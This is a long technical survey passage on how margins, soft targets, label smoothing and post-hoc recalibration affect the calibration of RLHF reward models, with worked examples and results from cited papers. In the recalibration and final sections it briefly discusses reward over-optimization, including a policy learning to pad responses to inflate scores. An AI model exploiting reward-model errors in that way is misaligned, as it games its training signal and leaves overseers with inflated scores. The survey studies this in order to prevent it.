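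Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, proved that minimizing a convex pairwise loss with margins can put items in the wrong order even with unlimited data and little noise. This older result is sometimes relevant here, but it is easy to read too much into it. Their proof uses three items, X, Y and Z. Half of all comparisons favor X over Z, 24% favor Z over X, 25% favor X over Y, and 1% favor Y over Z. No comparison favors Y over X or Z over Y. The right order is X, Y, Z, but with the logistic loss and m = 1, the scores that minimize the loss put Z above Y by 2.87.

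This example is weak evidence against margins, because Z still beats Y by 2.47 when m is zero. The paper has a companion theorem for losses without margins. The preferences in the example don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, and no convex loss of this type handles every such case. The example with A, B, C and D is better evidence against the margin, because the plain loss succeeds there.

*The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012), a longer paper by the same authors, proves a stronger version of the negative result and proposes pooling many judgments about the same query before fitting any scores. Pooling would suit a search engine with thousands of clicks per query better than a preference dataset with one or two comparisons per prompt. Tang and colleagues instead suggest training a model that takes both responses at once and predicts the preference directly. The gap it predicts between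 responses A and C needn't equal the A–B gap plus the B–C gap, so the margin link would be exact, but the model would no longer give each response its own score.

How much this matters in practice depends on the data. If every prompt has just two responses, no prompt contains a chain of comparisons, so additivity causes trouble only through how the network generalizes from one prompt to another.

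### Graded margins

With a fixed margin, anyone who knows m can write down the link between the reward gap and the preference probability. With a graded margin, knowing the margins isn't enough, because the gap that minimizes the loss depends on how strongly the judges felt as well as on how they split. For a pair that splits 75 to 25 under the larger Llama 2 margins, the best gap is 1.78 if every judge calls their choice "slightly better" (a margin of 1) and 3.7 if every judge says "significantly better" (a margin of 3). A gap of 1.78 corresponds to a 75% preference if the ratings were all "slightly better", but 56% if they were all "significantly better".

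A single link would still exist if pairs with the same split always drew the same mix of ratings. Someone would have to check that and then estimate the link from data. The ratings don't help much, because "slightly better" has no agreed meaning as a probability. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers define it by telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. The method also assumes that the probabilities assigned to the ratings average out to the true preference rate. This seems optimistic for any single annotator, since few people can judge what share of a population would prefer a response, but the assumption only has to hold on average.

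*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) goes further and treats the link as unknown from the start. A wrong link biases the rewards that a developer infers from preferences, so the paper develops ways to train a policy while estimating the link, or with ranking objectives that don't require one. It still assumes that the preference between two responses depends on them only through a single number.

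### Recalibrating on held-out pairs

A developer who doesn't know the link function can instead collect labelled pairs that the reward model never trained on and fit a curve from score gap to observed preference rate. Three methods of fitting this curve are common.

Temperature scaling divides every gap Δ by one number T and then applies the sigmoid, giving σ(Δ/T). The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out pairs. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, in σ(aΔ + b). Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down and assumes nothing else about the shape. *Know What You Don't Know* describes how the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm builds the steps. The algorithm sorts the predictions, and wherever the observed rate drops from one group to the next, it merges the two groups and uses their average. For example, four equal-sized groups with rates of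 55%, 62%, 58% and 75% become 55%, 60%, 60% and 75%.

None of these can correct a wrong ranking, because none of them reverses the order of two scores (provided a is positive). Their benefit to a margin-trained model is easiest to see on an idealized test set with equal numbers of 60%, 75% and 90% pairs and exactly the gaps that training with the m = 3 loss would produce.

| Judges who prefer the higher-scoring response | Gap | Sigmoid | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
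|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.3 | 91% | 68% | 59% | 60% |
| 75% | 3.7 | 98% | 77% | 77% | 75% |
| 90% | 5.1 | 99.4% | 84% | 89% | 90% |

The best temperature is about 3, which lowers the ECE from 0.21 to 0.05. But a margin doesn't stretch all gaps equally, so dividing them all by the same number leaves the reward model overconfident on close pairs and underconfident on clear ones. Platt scaling does better on these three gaps, but it gives 25% at a gap of zero, where equal scores should give 50%. If the developer enters each pair in both orders, symmetry forces the intercept b to zero and Platt scaling becomes temperature scaling. Isotonic regression is correct on all three gaps because the table assumes unlimited data.

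The ranking of these methods can change when data is limited. According to the survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), isotonic regression needs more validation data than Platt scaling to avoid overfitting its steps. In the example above, 500 labelled pairs would determine T to within about 9%. A single step of the isotonic curve, at a true rate of 75%, has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points with 100 pairs and 1.4 with 1,000, so a curve with ten reliable steps needs roughly 10,000 pairs.

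Researchers have tried this on real reward models, though mostly not to study the effect of margins. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on ordinary users' conversations using ordinal regression. It fitted Platt scaling to score gaps on half of the RM-Bench Normal benchmark and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half. That error is low, but it describes the model and the fitted curve together, on responses from the same source as those used for fitting.

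*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) compared ways of assigning training targets, and one of its main measures was how much they changed the size of the score gaps. It fitted a separate temperature for each reward model on 11,026 pairs and tested the models on 11,535 others with different prompts. After temperature scaling, the configuration with intact targets had slightly better log loss and Brier scores than the one with reassigned targets under every training objective, but the uncertainty intervals all included zero. This is consistent with the idea that some differences in training mainly affect the scale of the scores, but it doesn't establish it, because the intervals may also include differences that matter.

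*CHARM* (2025) compared reward models with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between chatbots' answers, and found that some reward models overrate the responses of particular chatbots. It recalibrated these reward models using responses from only two chatbots, one overrated and one for reference. This moved the win rates implied by the scores closer to those implied by the human votes, even for chatbots not used in the recalibration. A curve fitted to score gaps could not have done this, because the same gap means different things depending on which chatbot wrote the response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* makes the same point about prompts. A score may correspond to one level of quality for a coding question and another for creative writing, in which case a single curve would be wrong for both and the developer would need to fit a separate curve to each, with enough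 data for each.

Policy training complicates correction because it needs a score for each response. Temperature scaling can provide one by dividing every score by T. The other corrections apply to gaps between scores, and the corrected gaps generally don't add up. At m = 3, the margin link converts two gaps of 3.54 into log-odds of 1 each, but converts their sum, 7.09, into log-odds of 4.1 rather than 2. A developer could choose one reference response per prompt and score every other response by its corrected log-odds against that one, but the scores would then depend on which reference was chosen.

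Optimizing the policy can also make a calibration curve inaccurate, because the curve averages over the kinds of pairs in the held-out set and optimization changes the mix. Suppose that in 90% of held-out pairs with a score gap of 4, the difference in quality is real, and judges prefer the higher-scoring response 85% of the time. In the other 10%, the high score comes from padding, and judges prefer that response only 40% of the time. The curve will then give 80.5% for a gap of 4. If the policy learns to pad until padding accounts for half of the pairs with that gap, the true rate falls to 62.5%, but the curve still gives 80.5%. The margin link has the same weakness, because it also assumes that a given gap means what it did in training.

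*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* lists this drift among the reasons why reward model calibration remains an open problem even after such corrections. The obvious remedy is to label the current policy's responses and fit the curve again. This is practical for a temperature, which needs only a few hundred pairs each time. A step function needs thousands of new labels at every refit, and the policy starts to move away from the labeled responses as soon as training resumes.

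## The case that finite and graded targets protect calibration

Correcting scores after training works only as well as the link or curve that the developer applies. The developer can instead choose a loss that doesn't push scores too far apart. On this view, miscalibration comes from how a fixed margin enters the loss, and a margin in another form could leave the scores calibrated.

The main distinction is whether a loss treats m as a minimum gap (a floor) or as the exact gap to reach (a target). The logistic margin loss treats it as a floor. With m = 3, the loss falls from 0.69 at a gap of 3 to 0.05 at a gap of 6, so training keeps widening the gap. Over the same range, the squared loss (Δ − m)², which treats m as a target, rises from 0 to 9, so training narrows gaps larger than m.

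Much of the evidence comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO turns round the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If that policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β), then the score r must equal β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, so the chatbot's own probabilities can serve as scores. DPO applies the plain loss to them, −log σ(βh), where

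h = log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)].

Here h is the change in the log-probability of the preferred response, y_w, due to training, minus the change for the rejected response, y_l. The algebra is the same for a separate reward model, with Δ in place of βh, but experimental results on chatbots may not carry over to reward models.

### IPO's squared loss

The best-known loss with a target is identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023. The loss is (h − 1/(2τ))², where h is the gap and τ sets the strength of regularization. At τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5.

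Suppose a fraction p of judges prefers response A, and let h be the gap in A's favor. With c = 1/(2τ), the average loss is

p(h − c)² + (1 − p)(h + c)²,

which is lowest at

h = (2p − 1)/(2τ).

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) derives the same result in terms of the share of flipped labels, 1 − p. A pair gets the full target only if its labels are unanimous, and a pair with evenly split labels gets a gap of zero.

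At τ = 0.1, IPO's loss for a 60% preference is minimized at a gap of h = 1, which the sigmoid incorrectly converts to 73%. Solving the formula for p gives IPO's own link, p = 1/2 + τh, which returns the correct 60%.

| Judges who prefer A | Best gap, τ = 0.1 | Sigmoid | Best gap, τ = 0.25 | Sigmoid | IPO's link, either τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 73% | 0.4 | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 2.5 | 92% | 1.0 | 73% | 75% |
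| 90% | 4.0 | 98% | 1.6 | 83% | 90% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 99.3% | 2.0 | 88% | 100% |

A finite target therefore doesn't make the ordinary sigmoid correct. At τ = 0.1, the sigmoid is overconfident for every majority short of unanimity. At τ = 0.25, it is nearly right for modest majorities and underconfident for clear ones. Multiplying the gap by τ before applying the sigmoid, as DPO does with β, would turn the 60% preference at τ = 0.1 into a prediction of 52%.

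IPO preserves the strength of a preference through the curve of its loss below the margin, not through its penalty on overshooting. The squared hinge has no such penalty and only sets a minimum gap, but its loss is identical to IPO's up to the margin, so the two have the same best gap for any pair on which judges disagree. They differ when the labels are unanimous. The squared hinge then has zero loss at any gap of at least m, while IPO has zero loss only at m, so the overshoot penalty adds protection in that case.

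IPO is also limited because gaps between responses to the same prompt must add up. In the earlier example, 73% of judges prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and 88% prefer A to C. The best IPO compromise, read through IPO's link, gives 70%, 70% and 91%, an average error of about 3 points, which is half the error of the margin link at m = 3. Longer chains can produce probabilities above 100%. If 73% of judges also prefer C to D, and only neighbors in the chain are ever compared, the gap between A and D at τ = 0.1 is 6.9, which IPO's link converts to a probability of 119%.

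### SimPO's "target" is a floor

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a popular alternative to DPO with what they call a target reward margin. A response's score is β times its average log-probability per token, with no reference policy, and the loss is

−log σ(Δ − m).

This is the logistic loss with a fixed margin. Despite the name, the margin is a floor, and the paper describes its purpose as making the winner's score exceed the loser's by "at least" that amount. The earlier arithmetic therefore applies, and with m = 1, the middle of the recommended range of 0.5 to 1.5, the sigmoid turns a 60% preference into 67.5%.

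The margin did improve the chatbots' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers with a baseline's. Removing the margin lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% for a Mistral 7B model that had only basic fine-tuning, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% for a version of Mistral with more extensive instruction training.

As the margin grew, the model ranked a larger share of held-out pairs correctly, but its AlpacaEval win rate rose and then fell. Larger margins also spread out the score gaps and lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Meng and colleagues suspected a trade-off between approximating the true rewards and keeping a "well-calibrated likelihood", and left the question to future work. Likelihood here means the probability the chatbot assigns to text, so this isn't a finding about preference calibration, though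 it does show that ranking accuracy can improve while other measures get worse.

IPO, which has a true target, did worse than SimPO in the same experiments. Its length-adjusted win rate was below plain DPO's in all four setups, for example, 35.6% against 40.3% on the instruction-trained Llama 3 model. A bounded gap is evidently not enough to make a good chatbot, though these results aren't evidence that IPO is poorly calibrated.

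### How gaps grow during training

The best gap matters only if training reaches it. Xu and colleagues solved for how a single pair's gap changes during training when no other pair interferes. Under DPO with unanimous labels, the gap grows without limit but more and more slowly. Late in training, h is about log(β²t)/β after time t, so each doubling of training time adds only about 0.69 to the score gap βh. Under IPO, the gap's distance from its target shrinks exponentially.

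They then trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 500 competition mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. After 2,000 steps, DPO's gap h had reached 1,540, while IPO's stayed near 5, the value predicted for τ = 0.1. On six other models, DPO's gaps ended between 204 and 629, and IPO's between 0.5 and 7.2.

This is good evidence that the squared loss keeps gaps far narrower, but the evidence for logarithmic growth is weaker. The predicted curve explained 85% of the variation in DPO's gap. In a test with more responses per prompt, a logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line in two of three cases, but each case had only six measurements.

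Xu and colleagues also varied τ to test IPO's predicted gaps. The labels were clean, so IPO's link should return 100% in every column. The last row shows the results of applying the link to the measured gaps.

| τ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted gap | 50 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Measured gap | 45.9 | 26.2 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| IPO's link | 96% | 102% | 90% | 83% | 148% |

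The mean error was 33%. The paper attributes the shortfall at τ = 0.01 to the short training run and the result at τ = 0.2 to measurement noise. Whatever the cause, errors this large matter for calibration, because IPO's link is exact only when the network reaches the theoretical gap. At τ = 0.2, the network's gap was so far off that the link gave an impossible probability.

### Why conflicting labels change the answer

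Xu and colleagues write that the gap still grows without bound under the Llama 2 margin, which shifts only the starting point. This is correct when all the labels on a pair agree. When some of them conflict, the best gap is finite, as in the earlier result of 2.32 for a 60% preference with m = 3.

Their own theorem on flipped labels supports the same point for DPO without a margin. If a share ε of the labels is flipped, the best score gap is log((1 − ε)/ε), which is the calibrated gap for a preference of 1 − ε. When they flipped some of the labels in the mathematics data, DPO's final gap fell from 1,041 with no flips to 114 with 5% flipped, 97 with 10% and 64 with 20%.

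The flips limited the growth, as predicted, but didn't produce calibrated gaps. At β = 0.1, the theory predicts h values of 29, 22 and 14, so the measured gaps were about four times as wide as predicted. With 20% of labels flipped, a gap of 64 is a score gap of 6.4, which the sigmoid converts to 99.8% instead of 80%. Xu and colleagues account for the difference with a fitted constant, which they attribute partly to pairs affecting one another through shared parameters. They didn't measure preference calibration, and an average gap is only a rough guide to it. Still, the result suggests that a plain loss can leave a model very overconfident even where the formula predicts calibration.

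### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a small chance ε of being wrong, which gives the loss a minimum at a finite gap. The target probability for the preferred response becomes 1 − ε instead of 1. With ε = 0.05 and unanimous labels, the plain loss is lowest at a gap of log 19, or 2.94, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 95%.

Label smoothing applies the same ε to every pair, whether the choice was obvious or nearly arbitrary. It also counts disagreement twice if the data already contain it. With ε = 0.05, a 60% preference becomes 59% and a 90% preference becomes 86%, so the model is slightly underconfident, though this error is small compared with those that margins cause.

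Xu and colleagues added label smoothing to SimPO, which gives the loss a minimum at a finite score gap even when the labels are unanimous. That gap equals the margin plus log((1 − ε)/ε), so smoothing doesn't cancel the margin. With m = 1 and ε = 0.05, applying the sigmoid to the gap gives 98% rather than 95%. This has little effect in the paper's setup, where the margin is only 0.05 on the scale of the scores.

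The paper tested five values of the smoothing parameter ε, from 0.01 to 0.2, on about 60,000 preference pairs. More smoothing narrowed the gaps from 1,605 to 341, but they were still 20 to 36 times the predicted values. It's also unclear whether the gaps had stopped growing. The paper says the gap in the run without smoothing passed 500 and was still rising, yet three of the smoothed runs ended above 500. Accuracy was between 49% and 52% at every setting.

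The effect of smoothing on chatbot quality depends on the training method it is added to. On IFEval, which tests whether a chatbot follows checkable instructions, smoothing raised SimPO's score by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 points on three models but lowered DPO's by about 1 point on each.

### Soft targets from rated quality

A natural improvement on label smoothing is to give each pair its own target. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, do this with ratings of the two responses. If m is now the rated difference in quality, their method, MMPO, sets the target probability to σ(γm), where γ is a scaling factor. The loss is

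−σ(γm) log σ(Δ) − [1 − σ(γm)] log σ(−Δ).

The MMPO loss is lowest when the reward gap Δ equals γm, where m is the difference in ratings. A pair with equal ratings therefore gets a target gap of zero, and a pair with very different ratings gets a wide but finite one. A graded margin loss uses the rating difference to set a minimum gap instead. If γm is 1, MMPO stops at a gap of 1, while a margin loss with m = 1 keeps widening the gap beyond 1 as long as the labels agree.

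The sigmoid is the right link for MMPO if σ(γm) is the true preference rate, but nothing in the method ensures this. Kim and colleagues tuned γ for accuracy on validation data. For UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses from 1 to 10, they used γ = 2.2 for a chatbot with 2 billion parameters, 1.1 for one with 7 billion and 0.5 for reward models. A one-point difference in rating therefore meant a preference of 90%, 75% or 62%, depending on the model being trained, and these can't all be the rate at which judges prefer the higher-rated response.

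The calibration result is still encouraging. Kim and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Gemma chatbots on UltraFeedback, one with DPO and one with MMPO, and tested their implicit scores on the part of RewardBench drawn from older preference datasets. The DPO model was overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, and the MMPO model had a much lower ECE.

Part of this improvement may come from better ranking. MMPO's accuracy on those data was 67.7%, against 58.3% for DPO. If both models had an average confidence of 75%, the difference in accuracy alone would mean that DPO's ECE was at least 17 points, while MMPO's could be as low as 7. The test also compared soft targets with hard labels rather than with a margin, and it covered chatbots rather than separately trained reward models.

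MMPO also seemed to resist overfitting. Over three passes through the data, the DPO model's average gap on validation pairs rose sharply in the last pass, and its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations from 1 to 10, dropped. MMPO's gap stayed moderate and its score improved. On UltraFeedback, the best scores were close, 7.53 for MMPO and 7.40 for DPO. On a noisier dataset of Reddit answers with vote counts, MMPO led by 7.23 to 6.49, and DPO left the chatbot worse than before preference training.

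MMPO's small lead on UltraFeedback could be due to chance. Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench separates methods poorly and that minor differences may be random. In Kim and colleagues' tests, removing the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with tied ratings lowered DPO's score by 0.47, more than three times MMPO's lead.

The reward models provide more direct evidence. MMPO raised their average accuracy on RewardBench from 63.6% to 65.7% at 2 billion parameters and from 73.3% to 74.6% at 7 billion, although the larger model lost 6 points on reasoning. Kim and colleagues also used reward models for best-of-N selection. With ordinary reward models, the quality of the chosen answers peaked at N = 64, and for the smaller model it fell slightly by N = 256, whereas with MMPO it kept improving. Rescaling the rewards can't change a best-of-N result, so MMPO must have changed the ranking of some responses.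 The result therefore favors soft targets but doesn't show that calibration caused the improvement.

Later work on soft targets has had mixed results. The comparison in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* was inconclusive. Uniform smoothing lowered DPO's MT-Bench score from 7.40 to 7.12 in Kim and colleagues' tests, but *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that a smoothed version of DPO improved the average win rate on three of four models.

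### Margins that adapt to each pair

Other methods keep the floor but give each pair its own margin. The three 2025 papers below derive these margins from comparisons of preference strength, the model's current score gaps, and the probabilities it assigns to the text. They report accuracy, correlations or win rates, and their main results don't include a test of preference calibration.

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ask an annotator which of two preferences is stronger. If A beats B by more than C beats D, the model's current gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B. To keep training stable, they cap this margin and calculate it with a slowly updated copy of the model. The stronger pair's gap must exceed the weaker pair's, but no term stops it from growing further.

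The experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, with strength comparisons derived from the dataset's ratings. In one version, every preference appeared equally often as the stronger of two. In the other, preferences were paired at random, so strong ones filled this role more often. A larger reward model judged the win rates.

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation with rated differences | Win rate over plain DPO |
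|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | n/a |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 0.29 | 54.9% |
| Margin from ratings | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Strength comparisons, equal sampling | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Strength comparisons, random sampling | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

The fixed margin left accuracy and correlation almost unchanged, while random sampling gave the highest correlation and the best win rate. When Chittepu and colleagues replaced the strength labels with uninformative ones, the accuracy of the equally sampled version rose slightly. They concluded that the gain of nearly 9 points in accuracy may come mostly from the sampling.

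The correlation is closer than accuracy to a test of calibration, because it measures whether wide gaps go with strong preferences. But neither can show that every gap is too wide.

Sun and colleagues set each pair's margin from the model's current score gap, so pairs with a wider gap get a larger margin. A penalty keeps the margins from moving too far from a common value. When they added this to SimPO, the average of three win rates rose from 44.1% to 47.1% on a Llama 3 model and from 40.2% to 46.0% on a Qwen2.5 model, with almost no extra computing time.

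They describe the method as a form of label smoothing that adjusts itself to each pair. This comparison is misleading for calibration because their theorem equates the values of the two losses, not their slopes. On a correctly ranked pair, a larger margin and more smoothing both raise the loss, but the margin pushes the reward gap wider while smoothing limits it. The method reduces the pressure to widen the gap on doubtful pairs by shrinking their margin, but it increases that pressure on confident pairs and sets no finite target for the gap when labels agree.

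*ChARM*, a 2025 paper by Fang, Lin and colleagues (unrelated to the similarly named work on Chatbot Arena), trains a reward model for role-playing chatbots using margins computed from the model's own text-generation probabilities. The margin is the log-probability the model gives to the preferred response minus the log-probability it gives to the rejected one. As written, the formula sums over tokens, so a longer rejected response tends to produce a larger margin. The full method, which also includes a text-generation loss and self-training, agreed with human judges on 69.4% of pairs for consistency with a character and 68.2% for attractiveness, compared with 56.5% and 55.1% for a standard Bradley–Terry model.

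### Noisy ratings and self-reinforcing confidence

All these methods require a measure of how strong each preference is, which is harder to obtain than which response won. Chittepu and colleagues prefer comparisons to ratings, citing evidence that annotators who agree on the better response may still give inconsistent scores. But comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 which of two preferences was stronger, its answer matched the order implied by UltraFeedback's ratings 75.4% of the time, excluding ties.

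Random errors in ratings do limited damage to soft targets. Suppose the true difference is 2 points and γ = 0.5, which makes the right target 73%. If half the rated differences are 0 and half are 4, the average target is 69%, so the model is a little too cautious. Systematic errors don't average out. If GPT-4 rates padded answers 3 points too high, a pair that differs only in padding gets a target of 82%, even if people would split evenly. Soft targets are also too soft when labels conflict. If 60% of judges prefer A and each judge's rating implies a target of 75% for the answer they prefer, the combined target for A is only 55%.

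Taking the margin from the model avoids the cost of ratings but creates a feedback loop. When a reward model gives two responses the same score, the gradient of the margin loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.88 if the margin is 2 and 0.12 if it is −2. In ChARM, the margin is negative when the model assigns the rejected response a higher probability. The model therefore learns least from labels that contradict its own probabilities, which limits the effect of wrong labels but also makes the model's errors harder to correct.

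Sun and colleagues tested their method with random label errors, where this caution should be useful. With 20% of labels flipped, its average win rate on a Mistral model fell from 29.0% to 24.7%, while SimPO's fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, so the method's lead shrank from 2.1 points to 1.6. Random flips are easier to handle than consistent errors because they contradict the pattern in the rest of the data. If annotators consistently favor long answers, the model will learn that preference, its gaps on those pairs will widen, and the method will assign them larger margins.

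ChARM's self-training provides limited evidence of this risk. The researchers used the reward model's score gap plus its margin to pick confident examples from unlabelled data, then retrained on them. Starting from 2,250 labelled pairs per reward model, average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 62.1% over four rounds. Starting from 4,800, it rose from 61.3% to 63.1% in two rounds but fell back to 61.3% after four. The paper suggests this decline may be due to overfitting on noisy data. The results show that selecting examples by the model's own confidence can stop helping, but not how much of the decline the margin caused, because the experiment doesn't separate the margin's effect from that of the added examples.

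## The case that safe optimization depends on other properties

Soft targets, corrected links and recalibration are all meant to make a reward model's preference probabilities accurate. The most sceptical view is that accurate probabilities don't prevent over-optimization. On this view, over-optimization happens because the reward model ranks some bad responses above good ones or gives a few strange responses enormous scores. A reward model can have either fault and still pass a calibration test on ordinary pairs. Conversely, a model that greatly exaggerates the score gaps between responses may do no harm if it ranks them correctly.

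### Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores

Multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change which response best-of-N picks, and neither does applying any other increasing function, such as cubing. The function can even differ from prompt to prompt, because best-of-N never compares responses to different prompts. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model is optimal for best-of-N if it ranks every pair correctly, however poorly calibrated its scores are.

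Experiments on coding agents fit this. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to give an agent's attempt at fixing a software problem a score from 0 to 1, which is treated as the probability that the attempt succeeded. They kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts in it. Then they used each reward model to pick one of 32 attempts by the agent Qwen3-Coder-Max at each of 500 tasks.

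| Successes to failures in training | ECE | Tasks solved by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The worst ECE is more than four times the best, but the share of tasks solved varies by only 2.4 points. The highest share comes from a model with an ECE of 0.299.

But a margin can also reverse the order of two responses, as in the earlier example with responses A, B, C and D, and best-of-N would then make the wrong choice between them. Even a change of scale alone can alter which response pessimistic best-of-N picks, because it weighs the score against a separate estimate of uncertainty.

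### Policy training uses their size

Most reinforcement learning for chatbots depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. In its simplest form, training changes the probability of each response the policy generates in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average. A response 4 points above average is therefore reinforced four times as strongly as one 1 point above. A KL penalty adds a second dependence on scale, because the effect of a score gap then depends on its size relative to the penalty's coefficient, β.

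Some training methods avoid this. *RAFT* (2023) trains the policy on its own highest-scoring samples, so it relies on ranking. The paper hypothesized that this would make it less sensitive to miscalibrated scores than PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard RLHF algorithm, but tested the idea only by adding random noise to the rewards. *DDO-RM* (2026), by contrast, uses reward values to shape the policy's whole distribution over candidate responses. The paper acknowledges that this makes it more sensitive to calibration than a method that uses only pairwise order, and leaves a full test to later work.

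Many newer algorithms normalize the scores before using them. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Doubling every score therefore doesn't change this part of the update.

A margin widens some score gaps proportionally more than others, so normalization can't fully remove its effect. Take a response R, a second response that 55% of judges prefer to R, and a third that 90% prefer to R. If the judges compare each only with R, the best scores are as follows.

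| | R | Preferred by 55% | Preferred by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, m = 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| Score, m = 3 | 0 | 1.55 | 5.08 |
| Normalized, m = 0 | −0.81 | −0.60 | 1.41 |
| Normalized, m = 3 | −1.04 | −0.31 | 1.35 |

The margin makes the second response's lead over R nearly eight times as large. After normalization the distortion is much milder, mainly that training discourages the second response about half as much. If the group contained only R and the second response, their normalized scores would be −1 and 1 with or without the margin. Normalization would then give a 55% preference the same weight as a 90% one, even if the reward model was perfectly calibrated. For these algorithms, the sceptics have a good case that normalization removes much of the information in a calibrated gap before it reaches the policy.

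### Accurate reward models can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues make a different argument against judging reward models by one number, in this case accuracy. They instead recommend reward variance, which is also distinct from calibration. Reward variance is the variance of the scores across a policy's responses to the same prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn responses, so it is high when the reward model clearly separates the responses that the policy is likely to give.

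They prove that low variance makes training slow. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to 1 over the cube root of the variance, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the learned one. Training slows because a policy learns from differences between the scores of its responses, and if all the likely responses get nearly the same score, it has almost no signal to learn from.

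Training can be slow even with an accurate reward model, because the model can rank every response correctly while giving all the likely ones almost equal scores. Razin and colleagues show that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow. They also show that training can be fast with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if it scores one good response far above the rest. The variance of the scores also depends on the policy being trained, so a reward model that works well for one chatbot may work badly for another. Their proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the results comparing fast and slow training also assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response.

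The experiments tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a strong existing reward model as the true reward. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. A sixth, with perfect accuracy and low variance, was made by compressing the true rewards without changing their order. The results below were measured after putting all the rewards on the same scale, and they omit two of the five mixtures.

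| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised true quality significantly more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models raised true quality more than training on the true reward did. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures are rough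 because there were so few reward models, and the negative correlation is partly due to including a perfectly accurate model built to be slow.

*MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that the expected improvement from a policy update is at least proportional to the reward variance, and extends the analysis to GRPO.

A margin spreads scores out, and Razin and colleagues suggest a larger margin as one possible way to raise the variance. In their preliminary experiments, simply multiplying the rewards didn't change the trends, and they warn that it also amplifies the noise in the estimated updates. A margin might do better because it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. If a policy's responses to a prompt are all of similar quality, a margin could increase the differences between their scores relative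 to the reward model's overall range, though Razin and colleagues didn't test this.

But Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement among annotators only by shrinking the gap between two responses' rewards. Low reward variance may therefore be correct on prompts where people disagree. A margin would speed up training on those prompts by pushing the policy toward whatever a slight majority prefers.

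Moving the policy faster also doesn't make optimization safer. In the same Pythia experiments, the learned reward models that produced fast early progress plateaued in true reward sooner when training continued, and true reward sometimes fell. The accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true reward at a lower KL divergence. In a second set of experiments with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in learned reward, but it was inaccurate and the rise didn't carry over to true reward. Variance determines how fast a policy moves, so a developer who raises it without improving how accurately the reward model ranks outputs may only reach over-optimization sooner.

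### Rare, large errors

Preference calibration is an average over familiar pairs, but optimization searches for unusual responses. Liu and colleagues note in their statistical survey of RLHF that a reward model with a small average error can cause large losses once a policy concentrates on responses where the error is large.

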